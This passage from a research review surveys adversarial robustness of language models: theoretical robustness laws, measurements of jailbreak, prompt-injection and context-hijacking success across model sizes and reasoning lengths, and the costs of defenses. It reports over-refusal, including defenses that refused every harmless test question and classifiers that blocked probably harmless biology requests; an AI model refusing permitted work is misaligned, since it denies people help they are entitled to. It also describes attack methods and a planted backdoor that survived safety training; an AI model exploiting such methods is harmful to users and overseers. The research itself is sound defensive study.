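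These proofs concern particular solutions. For a broad class of smooth regression problems with noisy labels, Peng and Yang proved that every method that fits the training data exactly, or nearly so, has a higher worst-case error under attack than the best method that doesn't. The attacker only has to move the input onto a nearby training example whose label has a large error, because the model reproduces that error.

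More data can make this worse, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, an attacker who can move an input by 0.05 can reach about eight of them, and the largest error among those is typically about 1.8 standard deviations. With 100,000 examples, the attacker can reach nearly 800, and the largest error is about 3.4 standard deviations. A looser fit avoids the problem. The problem probably also doesn't arise when inputs have thousands of coordinates and the attacker can move them only a modest distance, since few training examples would then be within reach.

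### The universal law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke approached the subject from the other side in 2021. They assumed that a model fits noisy data and asked how smooth it could be. Their universal law of robustness applies to a model with p parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions below the noise level, meaning that its training error is smaller than the noise alone would produce even in a perfect model. Its Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which its output can change, must then satisfy, up to constants and logarithms:

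L ≥ √(nd/p)

With a million examples (n) of a thousand dimensions each (d), nd is 10⁹. A model with 10⁷ parameters must then have a Lipschitz constant of about 10 or more, while 10⁹ parameters allow a constant of about 1. If inputs have a length of about 1, a constant of 10 means that changing some input by a tenth of its length can change the output by a full unit. Fitting the examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many.

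The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. In many dimensions, a smooth function of such data takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, typically varying by only L/√d. To fit the noise, it has to deviate from that value in the right direction on many examples. The probability that a given function does this by luck is roughly e to the power −nd/L². A model with p parameters can represent roughly e to the power p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

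A linear model can't benefit from size in this way. Because p equals d, the bound is √n, however large the model.

The law weakens considerably without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for data in general, on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. The lower bound that holds for any bounded data is on the order of n^(1/d). For a million examples in a thousand dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.01, which is practically no constraint.

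A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, since the steep places may be rare. Bubeck and Sellke left the link to robust error as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address. It shows that a smooth model that fits its training data below the noise level can have low error on attacked training examples and much higher error on new examples. This is because smoothness limits the effect of attacks on the training set, but no model can predict the noise in new data.

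### Extending the law to classifiers

A model that refuses or complies is closer to a classifier than to a regression, and the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any of its decisions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes.

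They proved that a classifier whose training error is clearly below the best error achievable on new data has a class stability of at most about √(p/(nd)), as long as p is at least n and d is large. With the same million examples in a thousand dimensions, and ignoring constants, the limit is 0.03 for 10⁶ parameters, 0.1 for 10⁷ and 1 for 10⁹. Most inputs to a classifier with about as many parameters as examples must therefore be very close to a decision boundary. The theorem also covers classifiers whose scores jump abruptly, which is useful for transformers because attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a text, in general has no finite Lipschitz constant.

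### Why both conclusions can be true

Fitting data exactly hurts robustness compared with fitting the same data more loosely. Bubeck and Sellke's law instead compares small and large models that all fit the data to below the noise level. A model can be large enough for a smooth fit and still be less robust than it would have been with a ridge penalty.

The law also gives only a necessary condition. A billion parameters make a Lipschitz constant of 1 possible in the example, but training may still produce a much steeper function. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bombari and colleagues that enough parameters do produce a smooth fit in a linearized network, but not in a model that trains only the last layer on top of random features.

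Extra parameters can even reduce robustness. Peng and Yang describe work by Hassani and Javanmard on adversarial training of two-layer networks with Gaussian data. The best networks had more parameters than examples when there was no attacker, but such networks could no longer reach the lowest error against strong attacks.

### Tests on image classifiers

Madry and colleagues reported in 2017, before anyone had proved the law, that larger image classifiers resist attacks better. For images, then, the law began as an explanation of a known result.

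*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) repeated the comparison with 26 small networks of about 10,000 to a million parameters on three image datasets. Accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, rose with size and then leveled off, and some large networks did worse than smaller ones. Part of the rise came from better accuracy on clean images, and dividing by that accuracy weakened the trend but did not eliminate it. The attacks limited how much each pixel could change, while the law measures the overall size of the change to an image.

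The leveling off doesn't fit the law very well. Borji's test used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million, and the bound should keep falling until a network has that many parameters. Borji's largest networks had about 2% of that number. The images may vary in far fewer than 784 ways, and von Berg and colleagues allow d to be this smaller number, which could explain why the curve flattens early. But if researchers choose d after seeing where the curve flattens, they haven't used the law to predict that point.

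Other studies had found that larger networks were less robust. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that studies disagreed because of faulty tests, since an attack that fails for technical reasons makes a network look robust. They tested networks of increasing size, checked their attacks for every known kind of failure, and added a stronger set of attacks. They still found that the larger networks were more robust.

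The experiments by von Berg and colleagues come closest to the law's conditions, because nearly all their networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images. Class stability rose with width and then flattened, much like test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was only around 50%, so these networks were much less accurate than the ones people use.

### Whether the law applies to language models

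The law's main premise is that the model fits its training data to below the noise level. For a language model, the noise is the real unpredictability of text, since many sentences could continue in several ways. To get below it, a model would have to memorize which continuation each training text happened to have. Models do memorize some passages, especially ones that occur many times, but developers usually go through most pretraining text only once or a few times, and the training error stays well above zero. Von Berg and colleagues write that language models operate deep in the regime of exact fitting because they have the capacity for near-zero training error, but the theorem applies only to models that have actually fit their data to below the noise level.

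It is doubtful that language models even have more parameters than data during pretraining. For example, a model with 10¹¹ parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) would have one parameter for every hundred tokens. If each token counts as an example, the model wouldn't be overparameterized.

Refusal training is a better candidate because it uses far fewer examples and developers can train on them repeatedly. Suppose a model with 10¹⁰ parameters fits 100,000 refusal examples exactly. Whether the law constrains it depends on d, which has no agreed value for text. If d is 1,000, the bound is 0.1, and the model is already larger than the law requires. If d counts every number in the model's internal representation of a prompt, say 1,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each, the bound is about 6, and a larger model could in principle be smoother.

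No one has shown that text has isoperimetry, the property on which the strong form of the law depends. Von Berg and colleagues consider it an open question whether even images have it. When they weakened the property in synthetic Gaussian data by spreading the data out, the relation between network size and stability also deteriorated.

Text is also discrete. Researchers can measure distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most points between two tokens correspond to no text. An attacker who can only type cannot reach those points, so smoothness there gives no protection against that attacker. Smoothness also gives little protection over long distances, and a jailbreak may replace or add whole paragraphs.

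Bubeck and Sellke proved the law for squared error, which language models don't train on. This mismatch has turned out not to matter much, because Das and colleagues extended the law in 2025 to a family of training objectives that includes the common ones for classification.

The law therefore gives a reason to think that larger language models could be more robust, but it doesn't predict that they are, and it gives no rate of improvement to compare with measurements across model sizes. It also depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and developers tend to increase both together. If they grow in proportion, nd/p stays the same, and the law gives no reason to expect the larger model to be smoother, even if every assumption holds.

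## Measurements of robustness across language model sizes

Researchers can test three of the theorists' ideas on language models of different sizes: that making a model larger can make it more robust, that robustness requires more data than ordinary accuracy does, and that robustness can reduce ordinary performance. The most thorough test is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, who attacked models of many sizes from two families.

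### Size without safety training

The first family, Pythia, was built for research. Its developers trained every size on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, which makes it unusually suitable for testing the universal law of robustness. The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 39 from the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, to the largest, with 11.6 billion. The second family, Qwen2.5, is more capable, but its developers have not released its training data. Howe and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

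They replaced each model's last layer to turn it into a classifier, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of a single task. The six tasks were detecting spam, recognizing positive film reviews from IMDB, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. They used only the first four tasks for Qwen2.5.

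Classification tasks don't need a judge to decide whether an attack worked. *Does robustness improve with scale?*, an early summary of the project, points out that a spam email is still spam with a few extra tokens at the end. Small models can also do most of these tasks well. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%, so a difference between them under attack isn't just a difference in competence. An attack counted as a success only if the model had been right before it.

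Each of the three attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. One chose the tokens at random, one used the model's weights to choose them, and one used only its outputs. The table shows results for the attack that used the weights.

| Task | Models | Attack success as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Pythia | Fell from nearly 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | Pythia | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
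| Longer word (WordLength) | Pythia | No clear change |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen2.5 with safety training | Fell steadily |

When the Qwen2.5 models worked as classifiers, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

These results are consistent with the universal law, which gives only a necessary condition. But someone who took the law to predict that larger models would be more robust would have been right about film reviews and wrong about spam, and nothing in the law distinguishes the two tasks.

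The refusal task was the only one with safety-trained models. Howe and colleagues attacked each model only on requests it had refused when they were plainly worded. The smallest model refused about 56% of the plainly worded requests and the largest refused about 98%. The smallest model was therefore tested on the requests it was most inclined to refuse, so the real gap between the models is probably wider than the measured one. They think the steady trend comes from the safety training, because larger models learn more from each example.

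### Adversarial training and the need for data

Their evidence for this explanation comes from adversarial training. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples, the classifiers were accurate, but on several tasks attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Five rounds of adversarial training reduced this rate to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size.

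The result agrees in direction with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, since enough data for accuracy was not enough for robustness. In their Gaussian setting, however, a learner can become robust with more ordinary examples alone. Here, the thousand attacked examples from those five rounds produced robustness that 20,000 ordinary examples had not, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. To test the theorem's growth rate, researchers would have to vary the number of ordinary examples and leave out the attacked ones.

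Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation, because larger networks need more of it to process each example. According to the early summary, larger models benefit more from adversarial training. The final paper concludes more cautiously that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and that large models that started ahead kept their lead but did not extend it.

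Size did help when the attack changed slightly. The training attacks put the extra tokens at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues placed them slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. With the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The Gaussian theorems don't cover such changes, because they assume the attacker's limits are the same in training and in use.

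The researchers also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs. All the slopes for the spam task were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much computation only makes the attacker use twice as much. The curves for larger models were more favorable to the defender, so defense might eventually require less computation than attack, although this is an extrapolation from classifiers with one kind of defense.

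*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found clearer regularities in a related problem. Safety probes are small classifiers that detect problems by reading a language model's internal activity. Across 20 models, the lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power law in the model's size, and extra labeled examples helped more in larger models. Curves fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted probe error on the next model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These curves predict specific values, but they concern detection rather than a model's own resistance to attack.

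### Comparisons of chat models

The models behind chatbots rarely differ only in size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests each, first worded plainly and then placed inside published jailbreaks. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate was 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which tests a theory of small transformers on real language models, also reports that robustness rises with size.

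Much of the advantage of Pal's larger models existed before the attack. The largest Qwen2.5 model complied with 1.8% of the plain requests, and the smallest with 11.8%. The jailbreaks multiplied the odds of compliance (the ratio of compliant to non-compliant answers) by about 8 for the largest model and 18 for the smallest. On average, the effect was slightly greater for small models, but this difference nearly vanishes if the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The jailbreaks may therefore have raised the odds by a similar factor at every size.

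Differences other than size also complicate Pal's comparison. The smaller models ran in compressed form on a local machine and the larger ones on commercial services, and the small Llama models were from a newer generation than the large one. Size also did not reliably predict the rate across families. Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, had a rate of 41.0%, while Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion, had 25.4%. Earlier findings that Pal cites are also inconsistent. One benchmark found no effect of size within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but in a family derived from DeepSeek's models, the success rate of one attack rose from about 33% to 55% as size increased.

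Comparisons across developers show a weaker pattern. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. The correlation between attack success and the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. With only 13 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so it doesn't establish that capability is irrelevant. Within the Claude family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, with similar science scores, had rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family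 and training matter more than its capability.

AISI found that capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Its data came from an earlier competition with 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that competition in detail, so the two reports are not independent evidence. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) noted a slight upward trend in the same data but attributed the big improvements, such as the fortyfold rise in the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model, to companies' targeted work on safeguards.

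The pattern is similar without an attacker. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of ten recent agents and found that more capable agents tended to lose less performance, but the trend was weak. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 were one point apart on a capability index, yet their drops in performance on one benchmark differed more than tenfold.

A correlation between size and robustness among released models can help someone choose a model, but it can't show what would happen if a developer added parameters and changed nothing else. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion. Safety training probably varies too. The lack of a correlation is just as hard to interpret, since size might improve robustness while differences in safety training hide the effect.

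Measured robustness also depends on the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. If evaluators keep using the same attacking model, newer and larger targets will look robust partly because the attacker is less capable than they are.

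*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) followed a plan published in advance and applied one training recipe to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to correct risky attitudes in a model's answers grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.48, so a model 100 times larger needed about nine times as much. Because each example takes roughly 100 times more computation to process in that model, it needed only about an eleventh as many examples. Adversarial training shows the same pattern, but here it weakened among the larger models, where the exponent rose toward 1, the value at which larger models would need as many examples as smaller ones.

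In the same project, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior. They could remove the backdoor with at most 256 examples if they knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer without changing their weights. Varying the length of reasoning gives a cleaner comparison than varying model size, because the training data and safety training stay the same. The proofs about classifiers have no equivalent of reasoning length.

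Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Some tasks had clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem and ignoring any instructions in a marked passage. The success rate of attacks on these tasks often fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. It did not for requests for help with misuse, because attackers found wordings for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply its rules, but it can't clarify rules that are vague.

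Open models behave similarly. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. However, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of how long it reasoned.

Wu and colleagues also used a very simple model to predict what happens if attackers can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a probability of at least p of revealing something harmful. Then for L tokens:

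probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Measured robustness fell with length, as predicted. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning free of the injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. The prediction was fairly safe, since a longer text has more room for harmful content. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim, because a harmful token in the reasoning may never affect the final answer.

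More reasoning can make newer models much more robust. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores designed to steer them toward worse purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and then leveled off. Size had a less consistent effect. At low effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 scored 0%, 11.7% and 51.7%, while all three sizes of GPT-5 scored 0%.

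*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, because its training has prepared it for inputs like the attacked ones. The shopping results offer little support for this, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gained about 38 percentage points from very different starting levels. Bigger reasoning models also sometimes do worse. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family best withstood harmful text that researchers inserted into its reasoning.

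### What defenses cost

Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary performance along with robustness, so its main drawback is the extra computation. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, ordinary accuracy also stayed level or improved after adversarial training. This doesn't contradict the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker can reverse some of the clues that make a classifier accurate. An attacker who only adds tokens to an email leaves its original clues in place.

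The usual worry about defending chat models is that they will refuse harmless requests. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defenses, found two that cut attack success to zero but refused every question in a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *ASGuard* (2025) describes other defenses that stopped all the attacks but caused excessive refusals or a large drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which studied models that accept images, a second round of screening provided the only statistically established protection, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 1.0 to 27.5 percentage points.

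Other defenses improve both sides of the trade-off. Ordinary safety fine-tuning increased unnecessary refusals in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), but training models to identify the intent behind a request reduced them. *TERM* (2026) reports a defense that gave three models the best protection and the fewest unnecessary refusals of all the options compared, including no defense. The undefended models therefore weren't at a limit where any further protection against these attacks required more unnecessary refusals.

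The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which screens conversations with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that flagged only 0.05% of traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break it and found serious weaknesses at a lower rate than in the earlier systems. Unnecessary refusals and vulnerability both fell, so much of the first version's overhead came from how it was engineered.

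The loss of usefulness from safeguards rose again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Almost all questions about biology went to a weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but only 55.56% with the safeguards active, because they kept users from reaching abilities the model still had. By August, a retrained classifier had reduced these diversions in biology by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

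Some of the remaining trade-off between robustness and usefulness may be unavoidable for a system that sees only text. Anthropic still diverts professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for weapons. Someone planning harm can ask exactly the same question as a vaccine researcher. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues relies on the same kind of ambiguity. Information about who is asking can distinguish identical questions where better training on text can't, and Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers separate access.

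## Experiments on small transformers trained to do regression

Theorists can write down the exact rule by which some small transformers turn a prompt into an answer, which nobody can do for a large language model. These small transformers do regression by in-context learning, meaning they learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

### The regression task

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) introduced the usual set-up. Each prompt holds N examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_q. Every x is a list of d random numbers, and y = w · x, where w is a hidden list of weights, redrawn for each prompt. The transformer has to predict the query's y. Since memorizing one w wouldn't help with the next prompt, training pushes the network toward a general method for working out w from examples. Garg et al. found that standard transformers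 trained this way predict about as well as least squares, the best method for the task.

### One step of gradient descent

A transformer's attention layer scores each example against the query, then adds up information from the examples, weighted by their scores. Normally, a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A linear transformer skips softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

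*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that one such layer can carry out a familiar calculation. Suppose that the score of example i is xᵢ · x_q, and that the layer takes from each example its label yᵢ, multiplied by a constant η. The output is then:

prediction = η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

Gradient descent can fit w to the same examples by minimizing the squared error, ½Σ(w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², starting at w = 0. The gradient there is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w₁ = η × Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction w₁ · x_q equals the transformer's output.

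*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that when the inputs are standard Gaussian, no one-layer linear transformer does better on average than one that implements a single step of gradient descent. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that training from a suitable starting point reaches this solution. If prompts have the same length in training and in use, the second paper's formula gives a step size of η = 1/(N + d + 1) for these inputs, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and d is the input dimension.

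With 20 coordinates and 40 examples, η is 1/61, and the method's average squared error is 21/61, or 34%, of the variance of y. Least squares makes no error, since 20 noise-free examples are enough to determine w, but it has to invert a matrix, which one linear layer can't do.

The formula also shows which distribution shifts make the transformer less accurate. An unusual w does not, and neither does an unusual query if the prompt is long. But if every input doubles in size, including the query, the prediction grows eightfold while the right answer only doubles. Zhang and colleagues found that linear transformers remained sensitive to such shifts even after training on varied inputs. Larger transformers with softmax were less sensitive.

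### Altering one example

In the Gaussian proofs, the attacker makes a small change to the input the model has to classify. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can change some of the examples by any amount but can't change the query. The attacker tries to make the model output a particular number, which they call hijacking. They proved that replacing a single example can force a one-layer linear transformer to make any prediction.

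The proof uses the fact that the prediction is a sum in which each example contributes ηyᵢ(xᵢ · x_q), with no limit on the size of a contribution. An attacker can therefore move the prediction by any amount by changing one example's contribution by that amount. Changing only the label is enough if xᵢ · x_q isn't zero, and changing only the input is enough if yᵢ isn't zero.

However, the replacement has to be quite extreme. With 20 coordinates and 40 examples, a typical y has a size of about 4.5. To move the prediction by that much by changing only the label, the attacker needs a label of around 61, nearly 14 times the usual size. Changing the input requires a less extreme replacement because the attacker can point it in the same direction as the query. An input about three times the usual length is then enough.

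A person checking the examples might well throw out either replacement. Anwar and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the learned rule's inability to identify and remove outliers. Least squares has the same weakness, because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels.

If this explanation is right, a network that can discard examples should do better. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has a gate that can scale down individual examples. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) proves that after training on prompts with some corrupted examples, Mamba can stay accurate even when nearly all the examples in a prompt are corrupted. Linear transformers need many more examples to do comparably well. The guarantee covers only combinations of the corruptions in the training data, so an attacker could still succeed with a new kind.

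### From the linear transformer to GPT-2

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same regression task. These models had 2 to 16 layers and up to 12.7 million parameters. In an eight-layer model, changing one example's input again brought the prediction close to the attacker's target. An attacker who changed labels instead usually had to change several, whereas changing one is enough against the linear transformer. The theorem's basic prediction, that the weakness exists, therefore also held for a more realistic architecture.

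The mechanism did not carry over to the GPT-2-style models. Attacks calculated from the linear formula made these models less accurate but didn't make them output the number the attacker wanted. If the models were performing one step of gradient descent, the attacks should have produced that number.

Least squares seemed a better candidate for the method these transformers use, since they match its accuracy on ordinary prompts. Under attack, though, their predictions moved away from those of least squares, and the gap grew as the attacker's target became more unusual. Attacks built against the transformers produced larger gaps than attacks built against least squares, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that full transformers use a faster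 method than gradient descent that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. But with enough steps such a method also reaches the least-squares answer, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They transferred poorly between larger models, even though these had the same design and training recipe and were about equally accurate. This result is evidence against the idea from the Gaussian proofs that models share weaknesses when they learn from similar data.

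The transfer test was strict because the second model had to output the attacker's chosen number. A jailbreak has an easier goal, since any harmful answer counts as success. The attacks from the linear formula also did cause errors in the GPT-2-style models. The poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks won't transfer. Anwar and colleagues also caution that they compared only the models' behavior. Two models could implement the same algorithm in different ways.

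The experiments show that the same weakness can have a different mechanism in a slightly more realistic model. A developer who relied on the theorem about linear transformers would have correctly expected hijacking in the larger models, but defending only against the attacks in its proof would have left those models vulnerable to other attacks.

Language models trained on ordinary text fit the theory even less closely. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with gradient descent on the same examples. LLaMA's predictions depended on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. The theoretical construction also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's have far fewer. Shen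 and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis for real language models.

Adversarial training worked better than the theorem might suggest. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on prompts with three altered examples, and the models became much more robust to prompts with seven. The theorem about attack length gives a formula for a similar effect. Fine-tuning an existing model on attacked prompts worked about as well as training on them from the start. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy slightly for attacks on inputs and moderately for attacks on labels.

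### Depth and misleading examples

Adding layers to the GPT-2-style models did not consistently make them more robust. Longer prompts helped when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but not when a fixed share of them was altered.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper transformers better resist an attacker who may use only true statements. Such an attack works on GPT-2, which correctly names tennis as a certain tennis player's best sport but answers "basketball" if the prompt first repeats often enough that he is not good at basketball.

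In the simplified version, the label of an input x is the sign of w · x, and w varies from prompt to prompt around a typical direction. The transformer memorizes the typical direction in training and adjusts it to the examples in each prompt. The attacker supplies N copies of an example that closely resembles the query but lies just across the boundary, so its correct label is the opposite of the query's.

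Each layer of a linear transformer can perform one step of gradient descent. Li and colleagues proved that the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where L is the number of layers and n is the number of examples in a training prompt. Small steps keep the model closer to what it has memorized. Up to constants and logarithms, the error under attack is then at most:

c₁ − c₂ × (1 − Nd/(nL))^L

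More misleading examples raise this limit, while more layers and longer training prompts lower it. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found in experiments with linear transformers that accuracy fell toward 50% as they added misleading examples, but that deeper models stayed more accurate.

Deeper versions of GPT-2 were also harder to mislead, as the formula predicts. In the tennis example, it took 2 repetitions to mislead the version with 12 layers, 8 for the one with 24 and 11 for the one with 36. But the formula doesn't account for such a large difference. If Nd/n is 0.5 and we ignore the unknown constants, the term (1 − Nd/(nL))^L is 0.50 with one layer, 0.59 with four, 0.600 with 12 and 0.604 with 36, so nearly all the benefit of depth should come from the first few layers. The larger versions of GPT-2 are also wider and may know the fact better, so something other than the number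 of gradient steps probably made most of the difference.

The two studies' findings on depth may be compatible. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the model can fall back on a direction it has memorized. In the regression task, w is zero on average, so the model has no useful default guess, and the attacker may also use false examples.

### Whether robustness grows with the size of attention heads

*Bigger Is Safer* makes a more specific prediction. Its attacker shifts the distribution from which w comes by a distance ρ. Its measure of size is m, the dimension of an attention head, which is the length of the lists of numbers that the head compares to compute its scores. For linear transformers, the paper gives this bound:

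worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

If the second term on the right dominates, the shift that a model can tolerate grows as √m, so making the head four times as large doubles that shift.

The bound doesn't support this rule for all m, because the term with ρ² doesn't shrink as m grows. Suppose the error is allowed to rise by 1, with the paper's constants of 20 coordinates and 20 examples. If we ignore the terms of order 1/N, the bound guarantees a tolerance of about 0.6 at m = 16, 1.1 at m = 64 and 2.2 at m = 1,024, but never more than 3 at any m.

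The paper's assumptions are also a problem. Its derivations passed a proof checker, but the factor √(d/m) is a scaling assumption, and the lemma that is supposed to supply it doesn't contain m. Another lemma states that the trained transformer performs ridge regression exactly, which Mahankali and colleagues showed a single linear layer can't do. If the lemma were true, all such transformers would make the same predictions whatever their head dimension m, so m would have no effect on robustness.

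The simulations fit the rule fairly well. Across five head dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as the head dimension to the power of 0.453, compared with the predicted 0.5, so quadrupling the dimension multiplied the tolerated shift by about 1.9. The researchers used uneven inputs and heavy-tailed noise to avoid an artificially perfect fit. The range of head dimensions is wide enough to test the shape of the curve, but only within the simplified setting.

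The paper also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each had to label texts as safe or unsafe after a few labeled examples, some with flipped labels. A model's tolerance was the largest share of flipped labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Head dimension, m | Layers | Tolerance with 4 examples | Tolerance with 8 examples |
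|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The rule predicts that tolerance rises by 41% when m doubles. Between the two smallest models, tolerance rose by 8% with four examples and by 16% with eight. With four examples, the largest increase was between two models with the same m.

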